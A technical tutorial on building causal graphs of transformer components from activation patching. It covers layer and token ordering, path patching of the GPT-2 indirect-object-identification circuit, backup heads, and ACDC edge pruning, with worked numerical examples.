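# Causal graphs of transformer components: building them from activation patching under layer and token order

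## How a transformer's forward pass fixes which edges are possible

A transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), processes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and they often present their findings as a directed graph. The nodes are components (parts of the model), and an arrow, or edge, from A to B means that A influences B. A circuit is a small subgraph that accounts for one behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines circuits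 as subgraphs of a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a graph whose arrows never form a loop.

A transformer's program fixes the order in which its components run, and no component can influence something the model has already computed. This rules out many edges before anyone runs an experiment. In medicine or economics, by contrast, people who draw causal graphs often cannot tell from their data whether A causes B or B causes A.

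### The residual stream and what writes to it

Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 used in much of this research, the vector has 768 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, and the value of that stream at one layer is a residual state.

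Attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to each token's residual stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. To update token t, it computes a "query" vector from t's stream, and a "key" and a "value" vector from the stream of every token it can read. It weights each value by how well the corresponding key matches the query, sums the weighted values, multiplies the sum by its own output matrix, and adds the result to t's stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that reads one token's stream and writes back to that same stream. So within a forward pass, information gets from one token to another only through attention.

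In the standard design a layer runs its attention heads and then its MLP. Writing h for the residual states that enter the layer, Barez and colleagues give the two steps as

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

where Attn(h) is the sum of what all the heads in the layer write. Because each step only adds, a head's output in layer 2 is still in the stream when layer 9 reads it, unless some layer in between has written the opposite and cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a set of "virtual weights" that connect every pair of layers directly, however far apart. The same holds for the end of the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the model's final scores as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding.

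The sums are slightly idealised because they leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. The scale depends on everything in the stream at that token. Barez and colleagues omit this step from their equations because, they argue, it only reweights the contributions for a fixed input. It doesn't change the order in which components run.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the usual form of circuit graph, in which heads and MLP blocks are the nodes and an edge means that one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) treats each attention layer as a single block, which gives a two-layer model six blocks in order: the embedding, attention 1, MLP 1, attention 2, MLP 2 and the output. Attention 1 can read one earlier block, MLP 1 can read two, and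 so on up to the output, which can read five. The graph therefore has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 possible edges, all pointing forward.

### The forward order

Token order also limits which edges are possible. A causal language model learns to predict each token from the text before it, so its attention heads must not use later tokens. The causal mask enforces this by setting the query-key score for every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that token's attention weight exactly zero. Token 5 can therefore receive information only from tokens 1 to 5.

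Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, state the resulting rule for one step: the model computes the residual state at layer l and token k from the states at layer l − 1 and tokens up to k. Repeating the step over several layers gives the rule for any two residual states:

(layer a, token s) can affect (layer b, token t) only if a < b and s ≤ t.

Under this rule, which we call the forward order, an edge must go to a higher layer and to the same token or a later one. The state at layer 3, token 5 can affect layer 4 at token 5 or layer 9 at token 12. It cannot affect layer 9 at token 4, even though layer 9 runs later, because no attention head carries information from token 5 back to token 4. It also cannot affect layer 3 at token 6, because the model computes both states from layer 2. Every permitted edge goes up at least one layer, so no path can return to its start, and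 the graph is always a directed acyclic graph (DAG). The rule applies only within a single forward pass, since a generated token that is fed back as input carries influence from the top layer to the bottom.

An edge that the rule allows may still have little or no effect. A head may give token 5 a weight close to zero, or write its output in directions of the stream that no later component reads. Experiments are needed to find out which of the possible edges have an effect.

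Which effects count as direct depends on what the researcher takes as nodes. A direct effect passes through no other node in the graph, while a total effect adds up every route. If the nodes are the residual states at every layer and token, direct effects exist only between neighbouring layers, because each layer receives only the residual states from the layer before it. Everything layer 1 contributes to layer 3 has to pass through layer 2, so an arrow that skips a layer stands for a total effect, mediated by the states in between. If the nodes are heads and MLPs, a head in layer 1 has a direct route to an MLP in layer 7, because the residual stream between them is no longer a node. Two graphs of the same model on the same prompt can therefore have quite different edges without contradicting each other.

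### Order inside a layer

When the nodes are heads and MLPs, the layer number alone does not determine which edges are possible. Heads in the same layer run in parallel on the same input and then add their outputs, so no edge between them is possible. Elhage and colleagues describe them as independent for this reason.

In the standard sequential block above, the MLP reads h′, which already includes the output of the attention heads in the same layer. An edge from any of these heads to the MLP is therefore possible, but only within the same token position, because the MLP at token t reads only token t's stream. The reverse edge is impossible, and the MLP can affect attention only in later layers.

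Some models use parallel blocks instead:

h_next = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h)

In a parallel block, the MLP reads h, the same states that the attention heads read, so there is no edge from attention to the MLP of the same layer. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021, uses this design, as *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The purpose was speed. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes a larger model with the same kind of block, explains that summing the attention and MLP outputs first saves a round of communication between processors, and reports a 15% throughput increase in GPT-J's training code. *Pythia* (2023) uses the same design in a family of open models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, built for this kind of research, so the exception comes up often in practice. In the two-layer example, parallel blocks would remove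 the edges from attention 1 to MLP 1 and from attention 2 to MLP 2, leaving 13 of the 15. Code written for GPT-2 and run on Pythia without this change would include edges that the model cannot use.

How many edges these rules exclude depends heavily on whether the graph keeps tokens apart. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with eight heads and one MLP in each of its 26 layers. If each component is one node for all tokens together, there are 27,261 pairs of nodes. The order of computation rules out edges only for the 728 pairs of heads that share a layer. Every other pair can still have an edge, but only in one direction. If each component has a separate node for each token, the rules exclude far more edges.

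### A grid of three layers and three tokens

The forward order is a partial order, so it gives no direction to pairs of nodes where neither can affect the other. Programs that build graphs often use simpler layer-then-token sorting. They rank all nodes by layer and, within a layer, by token, then allow an arrow from any node to any node later in the list. This is a total order, so every pair gets a direction.

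Take three layers and three tokens, with a residual state at each crossing. Nine nodes make 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and sorting allows an arrow for all of them. The forward order needs an earlier and a later layer, which gives 3 choices (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3), and a source token no later than the destination token, which gives 6. So 3 × 6 = 18 pairs can carry influence. The 36 pairs fall into four groups of nine:

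| Arrow that sorting allows | Example | Pairs | Can it carry influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a later layer, same token | layer 1, token 2 → layer 2, token 2 | 9 | Yes |
| To a later layer, later token | layer 1, token 1 → layer 3, token 2 | 9 | Yes |
| To a later layer, earlier token | layer 1, token 3 → layer 2, token 1 | 9 | No, the mask blocks it |
| Same layer, later token | layer 2, token 1 → layer 2, token 3 | 9 | No, the model computes both from layer 1 |

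Of the 18 arrows that can carry influence, 12 connect neighbouring layers and can be direct effects. The other 6 run from layer 1 to layer 3, and their influence always passes through layer 2.

With L layers and T tokens, sorting the LT nodes into a single sequence allows LT(LT − 1)/2 edges. The forward order allows L(L − 1)/2 × T(T + 1)/2, because each edge must run to a later layer and to the same or a later token. This is exactly half as many when L = T, and about half as many when L and T are both large.

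Sorting permits every edge that the forward order permits, in the same direction, and excludes every edge to an earlier layer. But it also permits edges that the forward order rules out. These are hard to notice afterwards, since a graph built from any sorted list is acyclic. Being acyclic shows only that the builder put the nodes in some order, and a reader who takes it as a sign that the edges respect the computation will be wrong about as often as the builder included edges from the lower half of the table.

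Sorting by layer and token also can't order different kinds of node that share a layer and token. For example, the attention output and the MLP output at layer 4, token 6 tie, and the graph's builder must know whether the block is sequential or parallel to resolve the tie.

Models with bidirectional attention, such as BERT, have no causal mask, so each token can attend to all the others and only layer order limits the possible edges. In the small grid, any state in an earlier layer could affect any state in a later one, which gives 3 × 9 = 27 possible edges. The nine pairs of states in the same layer still cannot have an edge between them.

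### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find out which possible influences are real. They run the model on one prompt, save an internal activation, and substitute it for the corresponding activation while the model runs on another prompt. The rest of the forward pass continues from the substituted value, and the change in the output shows how much that activation mattered.

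The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that store the text's language, and may leave factual recall unaffected. Setting an activation to zero, a cruder form of ablation (removing a component's information), disrupts all of this processing at once.

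A common test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. The clean prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". A convenient measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities.

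Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run gives "Mary" a score of 15 and "John" 12, a difference of +3, and that the corrupted run gives them 12 and 14, a difference of −2. Rerunning the corrupted prompt with one residual state replaced by its value from the clean run gives 14 and 13, a difference of +1. The patch effect is 1 − (−2) = 3. The differences in the two unpatched runs are 5 apart, so the patch has restored 3/5, or 0.6, of the behaviour. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models encode causation and antithesis, scores its patches with a similar normalised logit difference, replacing one residual state at a time and comparing the answers "able" and "unable".

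The experiment also works in the other direction. Run the clean prompt and overwrite the same state with its corrupted value. Say the difference falls from +3 to +2. The patch has broken 1/5 of the behaviour, or 0.2. Restoring is a test of whether the activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and breaking is a test of whether the model needs it. (The usual names are denoising and noising.)

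Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain gaps like the one between the invented node's scores of 0.6 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. Suppose a component C works if it gets the right input from either A or B. Restoring A alone then brings the behaviour back, while breaking A alone does little because B still works. If C needs both A and B, breaking either one does damage, and restoring only one achieves nothing. The invented node looks like one of two redundant routes. Real models contain such backups, so searching in only one direction can miss components.

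*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference over other measures, partly because it can also detect components that work against the right answer.

Some patching results follow from the forward order. The two IOI prompts are identical up to the second name in the subject position, and later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so all residual states before that point are the same in both runs and patching them has no effect. After the final layer, patching any token except the last also has no effect, because the model computes its prediction from only the last token's residual stream.

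Variengien and Winsor's experiments show how layer and token order helps interpret a patching result. They took pairs of prompts, each with a short story and a question about it, and replaced the residual state at the last token of one prompt with the state from the other. In Pythia-2.8b, a patch before layer 13 changed nothing, and a patch after layer 27 mostly made the model give the other prompt's answer. Around layers 15 and 16, the model answered the other prompt's question using the story in its own prompt. A patch at the last token can affect only later layers at that same token. The story was still available, unpatched, at the earlier tokens, so the model must have retrieved the answer from those tokens in the layers above the patch. The pattern held in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task that they tried.

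### Where the direction of an edge comes from

A table of patch effects gives one number per node, but drawing a graph's edges requires a number for each pair of nodes. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that two different structures look alike when you patch one component at a time and measure the output. A may affect the output through B, or A may affect it directly while B reads A and amplifies the signal.

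The simplest way to score a pair of nodes is to patch one and measure the change in the other. Let u be the residual state at layer 2, token 4, and v the state at layer 5, token 7. We patch u, run the rest of the forward pass, and compare v with its value before the patch. If v changes, u influences it. In the reverse test, we patch v and compare u. The effect is exactly zero because the model computes u before v, from inputs that do not include v. This holds for any prompt and does not depend on a threshold for small values. The same is true of every pair that the forward order excludes, including those that sorting allows.

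If a researcher measures the effect at the destination node, no backward edge can appear, so the researcher doesn't need to impose the order as a separate rule. The same holds for path patching and other methods that pass on to the output only the change that reaches the destination, because no change reaches it for a backward pair. Any nonzero value for a pair that the order rules out therefore points to a bug in the code, such as a layer index that is off by one. To tell whether an edge is direct, the researcher also has to hold the nodes in between fixed.

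Other methods infer edges without measuring how patching the source node changes the destination node. One method patches each node separately on many prompts, records the effects on the output, and connects nodes whose effects rise and fall together. Correlation is symmetric, so it can't show which way an edge points, and two nodes may correlate because both depend on a third.

Joint effects on the output have a similar problem, which is easier to miss because the edge weights can differ by direction. Two residual states u and v in the same layer at different tokens cannot influence each other. But if restoring u alone raises the logit difference by 1, restoring v alone raises it by 2, and restoring both raises it by 3, both edges can still get weights well above zero. If the weight of an edge from u to v is how much restoring v adds once u is restored, that edge gets 3 − 1 = 2, and the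 edge from v to u gets 3 − 2 = 1.

In such cases the direction has to come from outside the data. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, 2026), which builds graphs from correlations and from joint effects, sorts components by layer and then by token to prevent "spurious backward edges". This stops edges to earlier layers but still allows edges within a layer or from a later token to an earlier one, and the patch effects will not reveal them. Checking each pair of components against the order of the forward pass would reveal them without further runs of the model.

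## Tracing a name-prediction circuit backward from the output with path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, produced the first detailed graph of a language model performing a natural-language task. It explains how GPT-2 small completes the IOI sentences introduced above, for example by answering "Mary" when the sentence about the store ends with "John gave a drink to". They worked backward from the output, looking first for the heads that write the answer, then for the heads that influence those, and so on toward the input. GPT-2 small is tiny next to current models, but its circuit is still the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside a model, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026).

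Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. S1 is the first "John", S1+1 is the token after it ("went"), S2 is the second "John", and END is the last token ("to"), where the model makes its prediction. The other name, "Mary", is the indirect object, or IO.

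The corrupted prompts have three unrelated names in place of the original ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats, so nothing in the sentence singles out one answer.

### Four forward passes for one edge

Patching a head's output and reading the logits gives only the head's total effect. To draw edges, Wang and colleagues needed the direct effect of one head on another, so they devised path patching to measure it. The method has a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of one or more later heads or the final residual state from which the model computes its logits.

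Take head 7.9 as the sender (layer 7, head 9, both counted from zero) and the query of head 9.9 as the receiver. The procedure is:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run the clean prompt again with 7.9 set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Record the query that 9.9 would compute.
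4. Run the clean prompt once more and replace only the query of 9.9, using the recorded value. Let everything downstream recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary clean run.

Freezing the other heads in the third pass blocks indirect routes such as 7.9 → 8.6 → 9.9. Leaving those heads unfrozen would give a total effect, a variant that later work uses on step-by-step reasoning. In the fourth pass nothing after the receiver is frozen, so the final score combines the sender's direct effect on the receiver with the total effect of that change on the output. A sender can change a receiver a lot and still score near zero if the output doesn't depend on that change.

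Path patching gives every backward edge a score of exactly zero. Because every head except the sender is frozen, the change stays in the residual stream of the token where the sender wrote it. Each edge in this graph therefore runs within a single token's stream, and information moves between tokens only inside the heads.

The third pass recomputes the MLP outputs, so "direct" here means "through no other head". The edge from 7.9 to 9.9 includes any route through the MLPs of layers 7 and 8. Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of their graph, although the model needs them for this task. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any one of the others had little effect, but knocking out all of the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLPs evidently do something necessary that a graph of heads cannot show.

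Patching inside such an MLP route can mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) patched a single direction in the activations of an MLP that lies between IOI heads. The patch changed the model's answer as if that direction encoded the positions of the names, even though the MLP contributes almost nothing to the circuit. The patch had this effect by activating a normally dormant pathway.

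### From the logits back to the first "John"

The first search used the final residual state at END as the receiver. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Corrupting 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues called these three the name mover heads. Their attention to the IO token averages 0.59, and they copy whatever name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's value and output matrices and looked at which logits rose. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

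Corrupting head 10.7 or 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These "negative name movers" attend to names in the same way as the name movers but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the loss when the model is wrong.

The researchers next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The values only supply the name to be copied, and the keys at "Mary" can't carry information about the second "John", which comes later in the sentence, so the preference must come from the query at END. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers corrupted these four paths together, the name movers shifted attention from the IO token to S1, so they called the four heads S-inhibition heads.

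S-inhibition heads attend mostly from END to S2, and they pass on two kinds of information: which name is repeated, and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. The logit difference fell from a baseline of 3.55 to −0.99 with only the position signal inverted, to 1.77 with only the name signal inverted, and to −3.16 with both inverted. They scored each signal +1 if original and −1 if inverted, and scored the name signal 0 if random. The formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name then fits the logit differences for all six combinations with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. This suggests that the model directs its attention mostly by the position of the repeated name's first appearance.

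The S-inhibition heads don't attend to S1, so some earlier head must have written the pointer at S2. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified two groups of heads. The duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 to S1. The induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to S1+1. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. This works only if the residual stream at S1+1 ("went") already contains the information that the previous token was "John". Path patching into the induction heads' keys at S1+1 identified the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which write this information. Three other heads with less distinct attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) act through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

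| Senders | Receivers | Input changed | Token whose stream carries the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | Keys | S1+1 |
| Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 and induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Values | S2 |
| S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Queries | END |
| Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits | Final residual state | END |

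Every edge goes to a later layer. Between edges, the heads move information to later tokens, from S1 to S1+1, then to S2, and then to END. The duplicate-token heads also move it directly from S1 to S2. The causal mask explains much of this structure. It blocks attention from the first "John" to later tokens, so no component at that position can mark the name as a duplicate. S2 is the first position where the model can detect the repetition, and the result then has to move to END.

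### How much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads (18%), including the negative name movers and eight backup heads discussed below. The study's headline figure is lower, at 1.1%, because it is a share of all pairs of a head and a token position, and each head belongs to the circuit only at particular tokens.

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues ablated every head-position pair outside the circuit by setting it to its average over corrupted prompts from the same template. They left all MLPs in place. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) points out that, because this test compares two averages, prompts on which a circuit does too well can cancel prompts on which it does too badly.

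Faithfulness also fails to separate good circuits from poor ones. A naive version with 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing any set of heads K should hurt the circuit and the model equally. The incompleteness score is

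|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the mean logit difference, C the circuit and M the whole model. Checking every possible K would take far too long. The scores were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and on these tests the 26-head circuit clearly beat the naive one. But a greedy search, which built K one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, found sets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set was 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. The naive circuit did about as badly. The sets mix heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

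The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit matters. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of heads K such that removing the head after K has already been removed changes the circuit's score. All 26 heads passed, with changes of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but the test is easy to pass. Two of the backup heads changed the score by only 0.04, and changes in either direction count. For example, with 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing the name mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

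Better evidence for the main explanation comes from testing it on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

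### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the knockout to destroy the behaviour. They repeated the path patching with the name movers gone and found that other heads had become the main contributors, and that the negative name mover 10.7 now pushed toward the right answer. They gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the knockout, excluding heads already in other classes. These eight heads are central in a graph drawn after the knockout but have little or no role in one drawn from the intact model.

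Other researchers have since found such compensation, called self-repair, beyond this circuit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it for individual heads across model families and sizes, on ordinary text, although the repair is usually partial. *Copy Suppression* (2023) separates two mechanisms in the IOI case. When the name movers are removed, backup heads copy the right name more, and negative heads suppress it less because they act against names that earlier heads have already promoted.

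A search for backup heads has to compare two states of the model, because scores computed for one component at a time in the intact model can be identical for a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They ablate each head with the name movers present and again with them removed, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. On the IOI circuit, their method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

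Some of the eight may not be backups in the strict sense. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so ablating the name movers cannot change their outputs. It can only change how later MLPs and the final layer normalisation process those outputs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues find that 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. Head 10.2 does compensate for the ablation, as its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 switches from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). Wang and colleagues had selected heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, which also includes heads that had the same effect before it.

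Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show how redundancy distorts the scores of the main heads. Restoring head 9.9 alone in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest gain of any head, but breaking it alone in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. They call the gap of −2.281 an interaction effect, because it measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the reverse pattern. Restoring one of them does almost nothing, since the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for the rest of the circuit to work on, but breaking one lowers the logit difference. Wang and colleagues used path patching only to break parts of the model, so their version suits the early heads in the chain and can underrate redundant heads near the output.

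Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on at all. They vary an upstream signal gradually, on a scale λ that runs from +1 (its clean value) to −1 (its value on the opposite prompt), and measure a downstream component's contribution E at each step. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise. They find a straight line instead:

E(λ) = own + γλ

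"Own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the upstream signal, and γ is the strength of the coupling. If γ is negative, the component already opposes the upstream signal in the intact model, and ablation only removes that opposition. Of the ten IOI heads that the intervention can reach in GPT-2 small, seven fit the line, all with negative γ. For those seven, the edge from the upstream signal exists before ablation, so a graph of the intact model could include it. The other three heads remain unexplained.

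### Giving each path its own input

Wang and colleagues patched one sender and one set of receivers at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to any set of paths from input to output. The difficulty is that paths share nodes. Their example is a network with two layers and skip connections:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The output of f₀ goes both to f₁ and directly to the sum at the end. Patching f₀ changes both routes. To separate them, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every shared part of the graph until each path has its own copy of the input:

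G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The expanded function equals the original when all four of its inputs have the same value. Replacing x₃ alone changes only the path through f₀ and then f₁. Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples it, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 12. Setting x₃ to 0 reduces the output to 6, so the path through both functions contributes 6. Patching the node f₀ sets both x₁ and x₃ to 0 and reduces the output to 4, a total effect of 8. The other 2 of that total is the direct effect of f₀ on the output.

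These numbers add up because both functions are linear. In a transformer, the effects of patching paths separately generally don't sum to the effect of patching them together, for the same reason that restoring head 9.9 gives such a different score from breaking it.

Path patching measures what causal theorists call a path-specific effect, the change in an outcome when a cause acts along chosen paths while all other paths carry its reference value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their patched output is a deterministic version of Judea Pearl's definition. Medical experiments often cannot measure such an effect because of a "recanting witness", a variable that lies both on the chosen path and on a route around it. The variable would need a different value for each path, but a patient's blood pressure, for example, cannot have two values at once. Here f₀ is a recanting witness, and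 Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that the residual stream creates this situation for every component. A researcher with full access to a network can get around it by computing the node twice.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip attention in each of 12 layers, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths, even without separating tokens or counting MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore test hypotheses about groups of paths. They specify the paths they expect to matter, give all the others the same corrupted input, and measure how much the output changes.

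They tried this on induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The standard account, in which a previous-token head supplies the keys and the queries and values come straight from the tokens, explained only 28.2% of what the two induction heads contribute to the model's loss. Adding further paths, including ones that let the heads match several recent tokens and repeat words from earlier in the text, raised this to 73.5%. The IOI circuit relies on the same pairing of head types, and its simple arrows may leave out a similar amount of detail. Even a high score would not prove an account complete. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them explains it perfectly, and the rest look irrelevant.

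### Faster searches and sparser models

Path patching needs separate runs for each sender and receiver, and Wang and colleagues chose every next receiver by hand. Algorithms such as ACDC later automated the search over edges. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) keeps path patching but shortens the list of heads to test. It first scores each head with two pruning methods that take little computation. One is based on the size of the head's weights and activations, and the other on how much the head's activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. It then runs an automated version of path patching on the heads that either method keeps. Pruning removes 56% of heads on average, and the whole procedure needs 60% to 93% less computation.

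The fast version is less accurate than the full search, and it never causally tests the heads that its pruning step discards. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it finds 19 heads that recover 82% of the logit difference, while the full search finds 21 heads that recover 97%. The two circuits share 18 heads. In GPT-2 large, the fast version finds 92 of the 193 heads and recovers 68% instead of 93%.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead of the search. They added a gate to every attention link between two tokens in GPT-2, which either passes the link's information or blocks it. They then trained the model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to the original (3.50 against 3.48). Only 0.22% of the links stayed open. A closed gate rules out an edge that the forward order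 would allow, so far fewer candidate edges remain. Across the tasks they tested, circuits that explain 90% of the behaviour need up to four times fewer heads and up to about a hundred times fewer edges, and the dense IOI graph shrinks to a small set of connections.

However, the simpler graph describes the retrained model. On IOI and a task about comparing years, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after the extra training. Draye and colleagues expected this because they wanted the model to reorganise its computation, but it means the sparse graph cannot serve as an explanation of the original GPT-2.

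## Automatic edge pruning and its gradient approximations

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-picked receivers of path patching with an automatic search called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher still picks the task, the prompts and the kind of node. ACDC then starts with the graph of every edge the model could use and deletes those that make little difference to the output.

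### How ACDC deletes edges

Because each component reads a sum of earlier outputs, ACDC can patch a single edge by replacing one term of the sum with its value from the corrupted run. The sender's output still reaches all its other receivers unchanged. The search goes as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompts and save all activations. Start with the full graph.
2. Sort the nodes in reverse topological order, so that each node comes after all the nodes it can influence. The output comes first and the input last.
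3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Patch the edge and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. If the patch moves the output away from the full model's by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

A deleted edge keeps its corrupted value for the rest of the search. The usual measure of the output is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With G as the full model and H as the graph so far, ACDC deletes the edge from w to v if

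KL(G, H without w → v) − KL(G, H) < τ

Each test therefore measures the extra damage to a graph that the search has already thinned out.

### A four-node example

In an invented example, a model has components A, B and C, which run in that order, and an output O. The order of computation permits six edges. B copies A, and C copies B and ignores A. A directly adds 6 points to the right answer's score. B and C are partly redundant, so they add 5 points if both reach O with their clean values, 3 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The full model scores 11. For simplicity, the test here is the drop in this score, with a threshold of 2.5.

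| Node visited | Edge patched | Score before → after | Drop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | C → O | 11 → 9 | 2 | Delete |
| O | B → O | 9 → 6 | 3 | Keep |
| O | A → O | 9 → 3 | 6 | Keep |
| C | B → C | 9 → 9 | 0 | Delete |
| C | A → C | 9 → 9 | 0 | Delete |
| B | A → B | 9 → 6 | 3 | Keep |

ACDC returns A → B → O and A → O, with a score of 9.

The order in which ACDC tests sibling edges (edges into the same node) changes the result. If it tests B → O before C → O, it deletes B → O and then has to keep C → O. This leaves A → B → C → O and A → O. The score is again 9, but the graph now shows C as essential and has no direct edge from B to the output. Conmy and colleagues normally work from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. For one task, they reversed the order of the heads because that gave better results.

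The result also depends on the threshold τ. At τ = 1, ACDC keeps every edge except A → C. At τ = 4, it also deletes C → O, which lowers the score by 2, and B → O, which lowers it by 3, leaving only A → O. The score falls from 11 to 6 in total, although each deletion lowers it by less than 4.

ACDC searches from output to input because the reverse order can keep edges that no longer connect to the output. If the search tested A → B first with the same threshold, patching that edge would corrupt both B and C and lower the score by 5 points, so the edge would stay. The search would then delete B → C, C → O and B → O, because patching each one would lower the score by less than 4 points when it was tested. A → B would remain with no path to the output. When ACDC starts from the output, it decides which of a node's outgoing edges to keep before it tests the incoming ones, so it deletes A → B as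 well.

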